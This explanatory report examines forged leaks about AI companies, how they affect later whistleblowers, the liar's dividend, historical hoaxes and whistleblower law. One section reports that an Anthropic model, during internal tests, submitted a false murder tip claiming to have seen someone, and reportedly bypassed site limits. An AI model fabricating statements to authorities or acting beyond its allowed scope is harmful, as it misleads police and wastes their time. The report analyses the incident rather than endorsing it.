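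The NSA had not confirmed this. Straight Arrow, relying on the *International Business Times*, reports that Warner was describing a red-team exercise, a simulated attack in which the NSA reportedly used Mythos to probe its own networks for weaknesses. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, said it would be a mistake to take the quotation literally and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions.

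Joshi is probably right, but he was inferring this, and the NSA has not published what it found. Warner was repeating what Rudd had told him, so even the original remark was hearsay. To judge how dangerous Mythos was, an outsider would need to know what access it started with, how much human experts helped and what counted as breaking in. The viral version was wrong about what had happened, but the test may still have revealed a serious danger.

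### Forged leaks about AI companies

Reliable sources seem to have examined very few forged leaks about AI companies. The clearest case, the fake Anthropic statement, was a denial of real leaks rather than an invented leak.

A more typical candidate appeared in July 2026, when a post on X claimed that an Anthropic engineer earning $2.2 million a year had accidentally leaked the company's internal "brain", a network of thousands of linked documents, and been fired the same day. The post had more than 1.1 million views within hours. Vaswani (2026), in *Viral Claim*, reports that X's Community Notes, which lets users correct posts, rated the claim misleading. Fact-checkers reportedly traced the article behind the claim to a science journal editor in Portugal with no known connection to Anthropic.

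The story is probably false, but Vaswani is a marketer who relies partly on Reddit comments, so his account needs checking too. His best point is that the picture of the "brain" came from a standard feature of Obsidian, a free note-taking program that draws linked notes as a web of dots. Anyone can install Obsidian and see whether it produces similar pictures.

Forged leaks may be common even though few cases have been checked well. Reporters usually ignore clumsy fakes, and nobody can count the forgeries that still pass as genuine. Newton might never have written about the fake he received if the Reddit post had not already reached millions of people.

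### A false tip from an AI model

False reports can come from AI models as well as from people who lie. On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, used a Philadelphia police website to send a tip about an unsolved murder. The model had seen nobody, but according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, it wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch.

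Anthropic was having the model make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. It told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid filling in forms. The police later found the tip in the website's records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The website had marked it as spam, and it never reached investigators.

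Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) calls the murder tip the first known case in which an AI model appears to have tried to give the authorities false information. Pennsylvania makes it a crime for "a person" to offer the police information about an offence when he knows he has none. That law hardly fits a model acting without a human's knowledge.

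The tip doesn't fit the usual distinction between honest error and fabrication either. No human reasonably believed it, and apparently no human knew it was false, because nobody at Anthropic knew the model had sent it. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic concluded from the transcript that Claude seemed to be creating example content and not trying to deceive anyone. Outsiders would need the full transcript to check this, but it is plausible given the task.

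Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, two days before it told the public. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Most of that time passed before Anthropic discovered the tip, so faster reporting would have helped less than better monitoring of its models.

A careful reader might have spotted two problems in the tip. The sender claimed to have seen someone who matched "the description", but the web page didn't describe a suspect. The sender also asked the police to make contact but left the name and contact fields blank. The police have not explained why the website treated the tip as spam, so it isn't clear whether either problem was the reason.

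A regulator with an online form for AI whistleblowers could receive similar messages from models. If it set aside anonymous reports that contain only public information, it might lose a frightened employee who was waiting for a reply before she said more. It would do better to send a question back through the form, such as which team ran the test. A model could invent that answer too, but the regulator could check it with the company.

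## What fabrication costs later whistleblowers

A forged leak can hurt honest insiders. Suppose a newspaper reveals in March that a leaked test log from an AI company is fake, and in June a tester comes forward with a genuine one. Readers who remember the fake may not believe her, and the company may find it easier to call her log a forgery too. Her log may also never be published, because the reporter she contacts is busy checking another forgery.

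The evidence for each of these harms is different. Researchers have run experiments on belief and denial, mostly involving politicians. The loss of investigators' time is harder to observe, though simple arithmetic shows how large it could be.

### Warnings about fakes and belief in true material

In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow tested whether hearing about deepfakes (realistic computer-generated videos of people saying things they never said) makes people doubt real videos. In the first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real video and half saw a deepfake of it. Half of each group also saw a warning above the clip that computers can now make convincing deepfakes.

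The researchers then asked how strongly people agreed, on a seven-point scale, that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised agreement by 0.5 points among people watching the deepfake and by 0.73 points among people watching the real video. The warning made people more suspicious of both videos but no better at telling them apart.

The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect abortion rights. Among 1,925 people who knew his party, the warning raised suspicion by 0.26 points and raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. People who saw the warning were also 14 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

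These are large effects for a two-sentence warning. But the warning was directly above the video and people answered soon afterwards, so the experiments don't show how long the suspicion lasts. Ternovski and colleagues also point out that they used online convenience samples and that people normally hear about deepfakes from the news.

A larger set of experiments suggests the suspicion may fade quickly. In autumn 2022, researchers showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips on judging the news or coverage of misinformation. Five of the six kinds of post reduced Americans' belief in false claims, by 0.14 to 0.37 points on a four-point scale, but four of the six also made Americans rate true claims as less accurate, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. The results for true claims were similar in Poland, but the researchers found no clear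 effect in Hong Kong. When they questioned the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared. If an exposed hoax works the same way, the fake log in March would do little harm to the tester in June, unless the story kept returning to the news.

Some information about fakes may also help. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reported that written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot deepfakes of politicians. This may be compatible with the earlier result, because the kind of information may matter. People who learn only that fakes exist have a reason to doubt everything but no way to tell what is real. A newspaper that exposes a forged log would therefore do well to explain how it caught the forgery, for instance by noticing that the log named a model version that didn't exist yet.

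People also disbelieve true reports for reasons unrelated to fakes. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments with 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020, which suggested that people tend to doubt a scandal that hurts their own party, whatever the evidence. Someone who admires an AI company, or owns its shares, might similarly reject the tester's log even if nobody had ever forged one.

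### The liar's dividend

In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a wrongdoer gains by calling true evidence fake when people know that fakes are common. They also warned that educating people about deepfakes has a drawback, because "a skeptical public will be primed to doubt the authenticity" of real material (quoted on the legal review site Jotwell).

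*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the idea in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between 2021 and 2022. Each participant either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is now to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

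When people had only read about the scandal, both versions of the lie raised support for the politician. Stressing uncertainty raised it by 0.17 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of readers opposed a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% who opposed one who lied. Support rose among supporters of both parties and among independents.

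Claiming that a video was a deepfake brought no clear gain in support in three of four tests. The exception came just after the November 2022 elections, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that partisan feeling was stronger then, or that more people had heard of deepfakes, but they can't tell which.

The difference between text and video puts AI whistleblowers at a disadvantage, because their evidence is usually text, such as test logs, memos and chat messages. But the text groups read only a short report, from which the researchers had removed most clues to its publisher. A log that a regulator has compared with the company's own copy is much better evidence than such a report, and it might withstand a denial as well as the videos did.

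Forgeries may also add less to a liar's advantage than the term suggests. In one experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared a false claim of misinformation with a plain denial and an apology. The false claim worked better than the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but it outperformed the plain denial by only 0.06, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Politicians were denying true stories long before deepfakes existed. But plain denials may also work better now because people know about fakes, which this experiment could not test.

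A newer German experiment found that politicians fared better when they falsely called a genuine video a deepfake than when they apologised for it. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people, most of them students, a genuine video of one of two American politicians slurring their words. They asked participants to imagine seeing it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk, then gave them either an apology or a statement calling the video a deepfake to read. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they lied, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. People who read the lie were also more likely to think the video was fake.

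Much of this large gap may come from the apology. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work has confirmed that he was drunk, so people will naturally think less of him. Unlike the earlier video tests, the experiment had no comparison group in which the politician stayed silent. It still shows that a false claim can make people doubt a genuine video. Like most of the earlier experiments, it found no effect on general trust in the media.

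### Who loses most from denials

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the liar's dividend as a probability. If people think that 20% of leaked documents are forged, and they have no other evidence about a particular document, they will think there is a 20% chance that it is forged. An accused company can exploit that doubt even if the document is genuine. If people come to think that half of all leaks are forged, the doubt rises to 50%.

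Digital signatures reduce doubt about the documents that have them and increase it for the rest. Suppose 80 of 100 documents are genuine and 60 of those have unforgeable signatures, so nobody can plausibly deny them. The remaining 40 are 20 genuine documents and 20 forgeries, so the chance that an unsigned document is forged rises from 20% to 50%.

Expecting leaked emails to carry a digital signature could be hard on the most vulnerable insiders. An employee who has already resigned can publish the original email with its signature intact, but one who still works at the company may have to retype the text or send a screenshot, because the original would identify her. As signed leaks become common, people will have more reason to ask why hers is unsigned.

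According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Tesla has already tried this kind of denial. Its lawyers argued that a court should not use Elon Musk's past remarks about the safety of self-driving cars because they could be deepfakes. The judge called the argument deeply troubling. But a court can more easily reject such an argument about a famous man's public remarks than about a log that only three people have seen.

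Even a denial that eventually fails can help a company. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which is about international criminal trials, argues that a claim of AI forgery can have procedural value without persuading the judges. Similarly, a company that calls a log fake might force a regulator to spend months proving it is real, while people keep using the model.

Denials don't always work on the public either. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how the Sudanese politician Ardol dismissed a recording as AI-generated. Most of the commenters in the study rejected his explanation. They thought AI could not have produced the recording's inside jokes and local slang, and some mentioned his poor reputation. People who comment on a politician's posts are not a representative sample, and AI can imitate slang much better than many of them supposed. But a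 poor reputation could also make people doubt a company's denials, especially if it has denied something true before.

### An investigator's 400 hours

Suppose an investigations desk has 400 hours and needs 40 to check a tip properly, so it can examine ten tips. If half the tips it receives are genuine, it will find five genuine ones on average. If only a tenth are genuine, it will find one on average, and equally skilled investigators will spend 400 hours per genuine tip instead of 80.

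A news desk loses genuine stories to forgeries only when it receives more tips than it can examine. Suppose it can examine ten. If eight arrive, it can check them all, and any forgeries waste its time but don't keep it from checking the genuine tips. If ten genuine tips arrive with ninety forgeries and the desk picks ten of the hundred at random, on average nine of the ten honest insiders never hear back.

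A quick check could help a lot. Suppose the desk first spends two hours on each tip, and this check passes 90% of genuine tips but only 20% of forgeries. If a tenth of tips are genuine, 27% of all tips go on to the full 40-hour check. The desk then spends an average of 2 + 0.27 × 40 = 12.8 hours per tip, so it gets through 31 tips and finds about three genuine ones. The table shows how this changes if forgers get better.

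| Method | Genuine tips found if half are genuine | Genuine tips found if a tenth are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Full check only | 5 | 1 |
| Quick check first, passing 20% of forgeries | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Quick check first, passing 80% of forgeries | 5 | 1 |

The quick check saves almost no time when most forgeries pass it. Convincing fakes therefore take investigators much longer to deal with than clumsy ones, which take fairly little time even in large numbers. The quick check also turns away one genuine source in ten.

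The figures are invented, but forged leaks do take up reporters' time, as the food-delivery hoax did for part of Casey Newton's weekend. Alexios Mantzarlis, who thought the hoax was a prank, told him in Platformer that fabulists can now "bog down reporters" with evidence credible enough to need review, on a scale that was impossible before. He added that Russian influence operations deliberately distract journalists with false leads. Someone who wanted to suppress a true story about an AI company could likewise send reporters several false versions of it.

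Journalists can also save time by preferring sources they already know. That is sensible for them, but an engineer who has never spoken to a reporter may then wait longest, no matter how good her evidence is.

### The Killian documents

CBS broadcast its report on George W. Bush's National Guard service on 8 September 2004, two months before a presidential election. It relied partly on memos that Jerry Killian, Bush's late commander, had supposedly written in the early 1970s. According to the memos, Bush had ignored an order to take a medical examination, and Killian was under pressure to improve Bush's record.

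Within hours, bloggers noticed that the memos looked as if they had been typed on a modern word processor. CBS defended them for twelve days before admitting that it could not prove they were authentic. Bill Burkett, the former Guard officer who supplied them, admitted lying about where he had got them. An outside panel severely criticised CBS's reporting but reached no firm conclusion on whether the memos were forged.

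CBS dismissed the producer, Mary Mapes, and asked three executives to resign. Dan Rather, who presented the report, stepped down as evening news anchor the following March.

The damage to the underlying issue is harder to assess. On the day of the CBS broadcast, *The Boston Globe* used Guard records to report that Bush had fallen short of his obligations. That evidence did not depend on the memos, but much of the public argument was soon about typefaces. Killian's former secretary said the memos were fakes but reflected what he thought at the time. Her account might have been useful evidence against Bush on its own, but by then it was mostly a minor detail in a scandal about CBS. Bush won the election, though nobody can show that the memos affected the result.

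Later that month CBS postponed another story, a report on the Bush administration's case for war in Iraq that dealt with forged documents about uranium from Niger. CBS said it would be inappropriate to broadcast the report so close to the election, and did not publicly blame the Killian affair. But it had broadcast an attack on Bush's military record only weeks earlier, so the affair probably influenced the decision.

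Some commentators went further and argued that the affair made broadcasters afraid to investigate powerful people. They may be right, but they are guessing. Reporters rarely announce that they have decided not to pursue a story, and news organisations had other reasons to be cautious, including shrinking budgets.

### Mike Daisey and Apple's suppliers

In January 2012 the radio programme *This American Life* broadcast part of a stage monologue by Mike Daisey about the Chinese factories that made Apple's products. Daisey was a performer, not an insider, but he claimed to have seen things most listeners could not check. He said he had met underage workers, and others whose hands shook because n-hexane, a cleaning chemical, had poisoned them.

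Rob Schmitz, a reporter in China, tracked down Daisey's interpreter, who contradicted much of his account. Daisey had told the programme's staff they couldn't reach her. The programme retracted the story in March. N-hexane had in fact poisoned workers at an Apple supplier, as Apple had acknowledged the year before. But this happened in a different city, and Daisey had not met those workers.

Scrutiny of Apple continued despite the retraction. *The New York Times* had already published an investigation of the company's suppliers. About two weeks after the retraction, the Fair Labor Association, which Apple had asked to inspect three Foxconn factories, reported that employees were working more hours than Chinese law allowed. Foxconn promised to reduce their hours. Critics doubted the association's independence because companies helped fund it, but this funding gave it little reason to invent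 violations.

Daisey later apologised to labour campaigners in case he had made their work harder. That is plausible, since a company's defenders could now answer any story about factory conditions by mentioning him. But his apology isn't evidence that a particular worker lost credibility.

Both issues survived, to the extent they did, because other people had evidence independent of the fabrication. Reporters had been examining Bush's Guard service for months, and labour groups had been studying Apple's suppliers for years. If only three people at an AI company know about a failed test and someone forges a log of it, nobody else may be investigating the failure when the forgery is exposed.

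### Do exposed hoaxes improve checking?

Exposed fabrications can lead to stricter checks, which should help honest whistleblowers because people have more reason to believe stories that have passed them. After the Killian affair, CBS appointed a senior executive to oversee its journalistic standards. *This American Life* began using professional fact-checkers after the Daisey retraction. A recipient who has once accepted a source's excuse for not producing a witness is also less likely to accept it again.

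Named sources with documents can still succeed. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, revealed her identity on CBS's *60 Minutes* after copying thousands of pages of internal research. Facebook accused her of misrepresenting the documents but did not call them forgeries. Seventeen years after the Killian memos, CBS was evidently still willing to broadcast leaked documents, and many people believed what they heard.

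This reply works less well for anonymous sources. Newton's hoaxer refused to identify himself, as a frightened employee might. Better checking may therefore drive away insiders who can't safely identify themselves, even as it protects those who can. Haugen had already left Facebook and had lawyers to help her, so her success doesn't show that a junior tester with a screenshot has nothing to fear from earlier hoaxes.

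Checking also takes time, which makes it less useful when a release is days away. A separate experiment on the liar's dividend found that a fact-check may remove the liar's advantage, but it can do so only for people who see it. If a company denies a genuine log on Monday and a newspaper confirms it three weeks later, the company may already have got what it wanted.

### How far this carries over to AI companies

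The experiments measured how the public reacts to politicians, but the tester's most important audience may be one lawyer in the Attorney General's office who can demand the original log. A vague warning about fakes shouldn't sway a professional investigator as easily, though a busy one might use it as an excuse to put a difficult report aside.

A denial could have a stronger effect on the wider public when it comes from an AI company. Most people can form an opinion about a politician's insulting remark, but few can judge a pathogen test. The rest have to rely on someone else's word, and the company will often sound better informed than an anonymous source.

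However, an AI company that falsely calls a genuine log fake takes a risk that a politician may not, because its employees may know the log is real and could report the denial too. In California, the denial might also break SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

None of these experiments tested whether an exposed forgery makes people doubt the next AI whistleblower. Participants saw general warnings or false denials, not a fake leak followed by a real one. The Killian and Daisey cases show harm to journalists and probably to one other news report, but neither involved an AI company or a later whistleblower whose evidence was rejected because of the fabrication. The forged Anthropic statement of April 2026 may have confused people about a real leak, but Anthropic soon confirmed the leak. It is reasonable to expect forged leaks to harm later AI whistleblowers, but this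 evidence does not show that they have.

Researchers could test part of the claim with an inexpensive experiment. They could show half the participants a news story about an exposed forgery from an AI company, wait a week, and then show everyone a genuine leak from a different company. Some participants would see a named source and others an anonymous one, and some would also read a denial. If exposed forgeries reduce trust in later leaks, participants who had read about the forgery would believe the genuine leak less. Researchers could also see whether a name or a document protects against this effect.

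Insiders who never come forward would be harder to study. An engineer who has watched the public mock a fake whistleblower may decide that nobody would believe her either. Because she sends no tip, she doesn't appear in a newspaper's records, and researchers would have to survey AI employees to find her.

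## Rules that punish lies and protect honest mistakes

A regulator that demands strong proof from AI whistleblowers will accept few forgeries, but it will also turn away honest insiders who know only part of what happened. A tester may have watched a model fail but have no copy of the log. A colleague who has the log may not know that the company published a false summary. Both have something true to report, even though neither can prove that the company lied.

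### How much proof to demand

Suppose a regulator receives 50 true reports and 50 forgeries. The table uses invented figures to show what might happen under three standards.

| What the regulator demands | Forgeries accepted | True reports lost |
|---|---|---|
| A specific, plausible account | 30 | 2 |
| The account and a document | 15 | 15 |
| The account, a document and a second insider | 3 | 35 |

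The best standard depends on which mistake does more harm. If losing a true report is twice as bad as accepting a forgery, the loosest standard is best, with a total harm of 30 + 2 × 2 = 34, compared with 45 for the middle standard and 73 for the strictest. If accepting a forgery is twice as bad as losing a true report, the strictest standard is best, with a total of 2 × 3 + 35 = 41, compared with 45 for the middle standard and 62 for the loosest.

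A regulator should therefore demand very little before it asks a company for a log, and much more before it fines the company.

The table assumes that people send the same reports whatever the standard, but an insider who hears that she needs a second witness may never send one.

### Punishing people who knew

Article 23(2) of the European Union's whistleblower directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), requires member states to punish people who knowingly report or publish false information, and to make compensation available for the resulting damage. Each country chooses its own penalty and may treat whistleblowers more generously than the directive requires, but it may not drop the penalty.

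Under the directive's preamble, protection covers honest mistakes and reasonable suspicions without positive evidence, but not unsubstantiated rumour. Someone who sincerely believes such a rumour can therefore lose her job for repeating it, but she can't be punished under Article 23(2) because she hasn't knowingly lied.

Under eCFR's *§ 240.21F-8 Eligibility and forms*, the SEC denies an award to anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement, or who uses a document she knows is false to mislead the agency. The SEC can also permanently bar her from the award programme. But it can impose the same bar on someone who makes three frivolous award applications, even if she believed they were true. For each of the first three applications, it must warn her and give her 30 days to withdraw it.

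These bars mostly deal with people seeking rewards. According to the National Law Review, one claimant filed 196 applications, and all but one lacked even a superficial connection to the case. The SEC found that this person had knowingly made false statements for years, and that investigating the applications had delayed awards to people with good claims. In another order, the SEC barred a claimant who had filed hundreds of applications and kept withdrawing and resubmitting them. Both cases involved claims for rewards rather than forged leaks.

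Under a federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, knowingly and willfully making a materially false statement to the federal government is punishable by up to five years in prison. The statute doesn't normally cover a lie to a newspaper or to California's Attorney General. The man behind the food-delivery hoax lied to Reddit users and a reporter, so he probably couldn't have been prosecuted under this law even if somebody had found him.

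Serious penalties make sense only for people who knew they were lying. A forger can avoid the penalty by not forging anything, but an engineer who has misread a log doesn't know she has made a mistake. If honest mistakes were punished too, her only sure way to avoid a penalty would be never to report. The SEC's rule on frivolous applications is a reasonable exception, because the applicant gets a warning first and loses only the chance of future awards.

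Threats of prosecution can still silence honest people. A prosecutor would have to prove that the engineer knew her report was false, but she might spend months under investigation before anyone decided that she hadn't known. Sayidali and colleagues cite a report by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, which found that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced. A letter from company lawyers that mentions five years in prison could have the same effect.

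The directive partly deals with this by also requiring penalties for anyone who brings vexatious proceedings against a whistleblower. American legislators could go further and ban baseless threats. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 is a precedent, because a company can break it by imposing a silencing agreement, even if the agreement never silences anyone. One such case ended in an $18 million penalty.

### When rewards invite false reports

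Critics of paying whistleblowers say rewards encourage people to invent wrongdoing. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, worked out when this would happen. In their model, a company decides whether to break the law, and an employee who sees what it did decides whether to report the company. A court then convicts or acquits the company. The court can make mistakes, but it is right more than half the time, whether the company is guilty or innocent. The employee cares only about money. If she reports, she receives a reward *R* if the court convicts and pays a penalty *f* if it acquits.

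Let *q* be the chance that a report succeeds, *R* the reward if it does, and *f* the penalty if it fails. The employee gains from reporting if *q* × *R* exceeds (1 − *q*) × *f*. Suppose the court convicts 70% of guilty companies and 10% of innocent ones, and the reward is $1 million. A liar will report if the penalty is below about $111,000, and an honest employee will stay silent if it is above about $2.33 million. Any penalty between those figures stops the liar without silencing the honest employee. Setting the penalty equal to the reward always works in this model.

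Retaliation makes larger rewards necessary. If reporting costs the employee *P* in lost pay or a ruined career, and the penalty is *f*, Buccirossi and colleagues show that a reward of *R* = *f* + 2*P* is enough. An engineer who stands to lose $2 million in shares and faces a $1 million penalty would need a reward of $5 million. An honest report would then be worth 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 1 − 2 = $1.2 million to her on average, while a false one would cost her $2.4 million.

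False reports also give companies less reason to obey the law. If the fine is $10 million and employees report only real offences, breaking the law costs a company $7 million on average. If employees report everything, an innocent company also pays $1 million on average, so breaking the law costs only $6 million more than obeying it. If the standard of proof is so strict that nobody reports, a company that breaks the law pays nothing.

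In the model, the employee always knows whether her company is guilty. Suppose instead that she is only 60% sure. Her report then has a 46% chance of succeeding (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1). If the reward and the penalty are both $1 million, she loses $80,000 on average by reporting, so she stays silent even though she is probably right. Buccirossi and colleagues also consider a second trial to decide whether the employee lied. If that court wrongly convicted only 5% of honest employees whose reports had failed, she would gain about $433,000 on average by reporting. This is another reason to punish only people who knew their reports were false.

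The three economists wrote on VoxEU that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem for the American reward programmes. Their paper cites a study of American corporate fraud between 1996 and 2004, in which employees uncovered 41% of cases in industries where rewards were available and 14% elsewhere, though those industries may differ in other ways.

The model fits forged AI leaks less well. SB 53 offers no rewards, and a forger may want attention, revenge or a fall in a company's share price, which a legislature can't reduce. A penalty also deters only people who expect to be identified. The model is most useful here for showing that more accurate courts always help, while changing the reward, the penalty or the standard of proof can do harm as well as good.

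Harsher punishment for companies can also backfire. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, study a powerful person who might abuse several people. If conviction would hurt him far more than abuse benefits him, he has reason not to abuse a second person after the first. A victim then has reason to think nobody else has a true complaint, but her report will achieve little unless someone else also reports. In the end, reports reveal almost nothing about who was abused, and abuse becomes common. One remedy is to reduce the punishment. This result may not apply to a failed safety test, because colleagues who watched it know they saw the same thing.

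### Hiding the fact that someone reported

An investigator who intervenes after every report, and only after reports, exposes the people who make them. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró I Miquel (2019) model an investigator, a possible wrongdoer and a witness whose report nobody can verify directly. The wrongdoer can credibly threaten to punish the witness if the investigator intervenes. If the investigator intervenes only after a report, any intervention proves that the witness talked, so the threat may keep her quiet.

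The investigator can weaken the threat by sometimes intervening when nobody has reported and sometimes holding back when somebody has. Suppose the wrongdoer threatens to make the witness lose $1 million if the investigator intervenes. If the investigator intervenes after every report and never otherwise, reporting costs her $1 million. If he intervenes after 60% of reports and in 20% of cases without one, reporting raises her expected loss by only $400,000, from $200,000 to $600,000. The threat also becomes more expensive for the wrongdoer, because he may have to carry it out even when she has said nothing.

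The drawback is that 40% of reports lead to nothing, which is unacceptable if a report says that a model can help someone make a pathogen. But there are few frontier developers, so a regulator could inspect all of them every few months and look into most reports at the next visit. The company then couldn't infer from an inspection that someone had reported it. For an urgent danger, the regulator would have to inspect immediately and accept a greater risk of exposing the source.

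### Intermediaries, expert regulators and sealed evidence

Before reporting anything, insiders can use AIWI's Third Opinion service, which Ganz and Koch describe in their guide, to consult independent experts anonymously and without revealing confidential information. An expert might prevent an honest mistake by explaining that a worrying result is normal for an early version of a model. But an expert who can't see the confidential evidence may miss the mistake, or wrongly reassure someone who has found a real danger.

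An intermediary could also check an insider's identity once and then vouch for her to a regulator and a newspaper, so that fewer people learn her name. This would concentrate the risk in one place, since a court might order the intermediary to hand over its records. A lawyer has an advantage as an intermediary because the law generally keeps communications between lawyers and their clients confidential.

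Regulators who can test technical claims would help even more. Ganz and Koch recommend that any agency receiving AI reports have ready access to experts who can evaluate them. If a tester says that a model gives dangerous help with pathogens, a regulator with access to that model could repeat the test. The tester wouldn't need to copy the log, and repeating the test would expose a forged one. This could reduce both kinds of mistake in the table, whereas changing the standard of proof reduces one but increases the other. The regulator would need the power to demand the exact version the tester used, because the company might have fixed the model since the test.

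Expertise doesn't help if nobody knows what to do with a report. Bullock and Arnold warned California that, by default, there might be no clear chain of command for processing reports or passing them to the people who need them.

Sealed deposits could help people who each hold part of the evidence. An insider gives an encrypted account to a trusted organisation, which opens it only if a second insider deposits an account of the same event. For example, a tester who saw a failure and a colleague who has the log could corroborate each other without either coming forward first. The organisation must check who the depositors are, or one forger could make both deposits. Because a second insider may never appear, it should also let depositors choose a date on which it will send their accounts to a regulator anyway.

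### Publishing in stages and correcting mistakes

A newspaper that has confirmed only part of a leak can publish that part first. It might report that two people saw a model fail a test, and hold back the test log until an expert has examined it. If the log turns out to be fake, the newspaper can still stand by what the two people told it. If the company denies the test took place, the newspaper can compare the denial with evidence the company hasn't seen. However, a story without the log is easier to dismiss, and the company gains time to look for the source.

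Anyone who has spread a forgery should correct it as soon as they learn the truth, in the same place they published it. A correction in a later article won't reach people who find the original through a search. The correction should also explain what remains true. CBS might have done less damage to the underlying story if it had quickly distinguished the Killian memos from the Guard records.

The rules should make it safe to admit a mistake. If an insider discovers that a document she passed on is fake and reports this promptly, her correction should count as evidence that she acted honestly. The SEC's 30-day withdrawal period is a useful precedent.

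### Model laws and employers' objections

Ganz and Koch's model law would protect any report based on a reasonable belief, whatever the whistleblower's motive. It would explicitly cover warnings that safety researchers give as part of their normal work. If a company punished someone within 90 days of a protected report, the law would presume retaliation. Fines would rise with the company's revenue, and managers who retaliated could face criminal charges. Someone who fabricated a report would get no protection, because they would have no reasonable belief in it, but the model law includes no penalty for false reports.

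Employers have long complained that whistleblower laws encourage bad-faith claims. Buccirossi and colleagues quote a 2013 Transparency International report in which employers' representatives feared that a bill would expose them to "false or malicious claims". A 90-day presumption would strengthen this complaint, since an engineer who expects to be fired could first file a weak report to gain its protection.

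In a model by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, unproductive employees use false reports to postpone their dismissal. The model suggests that protection should perhaps begin only after a court has judged the report. Buccirossi and colleagues object that the model treats court cases as instantaneous, although they can take years, and ignores the possibility of punishing liars. Their objection is convincing, because an honest engineer would have no protection while she waited for the judgment, when she most needed it. If an engineer files a report only to delay her dismissal, the company can show the court that it had already decided to dismiss her.

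Ganz and Koch would also let employees recover their legal fees when they win, but would never let employers do so. Legislators could reasonably make an exception and let an employer recover fees when a court finds that the employee fabricated evidence. They could also penalize knowingly false reports to state officials, which the federal statute normally doesn't cover, as long as they banned vexatious prosecutions. These changes would answer much of the bad-faith objection without making honest mistakes riskier.

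AI companies have reportedly worried more about trade secrets. Under the directive's sensible compromise, a whistleblower may disclose a trade secret if she reasonably believes this is necessary to reveal a breach, and an authority that receives one may use it only as far as proper follow-up requires.

Managers who oppose whistleblower laws don't necessarily speak for their shareholders. According to a study that Buccirossi and colleagues cite, companies that had lobbied against the SEC's reward programme saw unusually high share returns around the events that brought it into force. Investors apparently expected to benefit from the programme, especially at companies with poor compliance. But this evidence doesn't answer the objection about trade secrets, because shareholders, who lose money when managers commit fraud, might also lose money if a model design leaked.

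Ganz and Koch, Sayidali and colleagues, and Bullock and Arnold don't discuss forged leaks when they make their case about AI whistleblower laws. All of them favour stronger protection, so they had little reason to raise an argument that might help their opponents. Legislators or lobbyists may still have used a forged leak to oppose a bill. Checking would require reading the hearing transcripts and the companies' letters to legislators.
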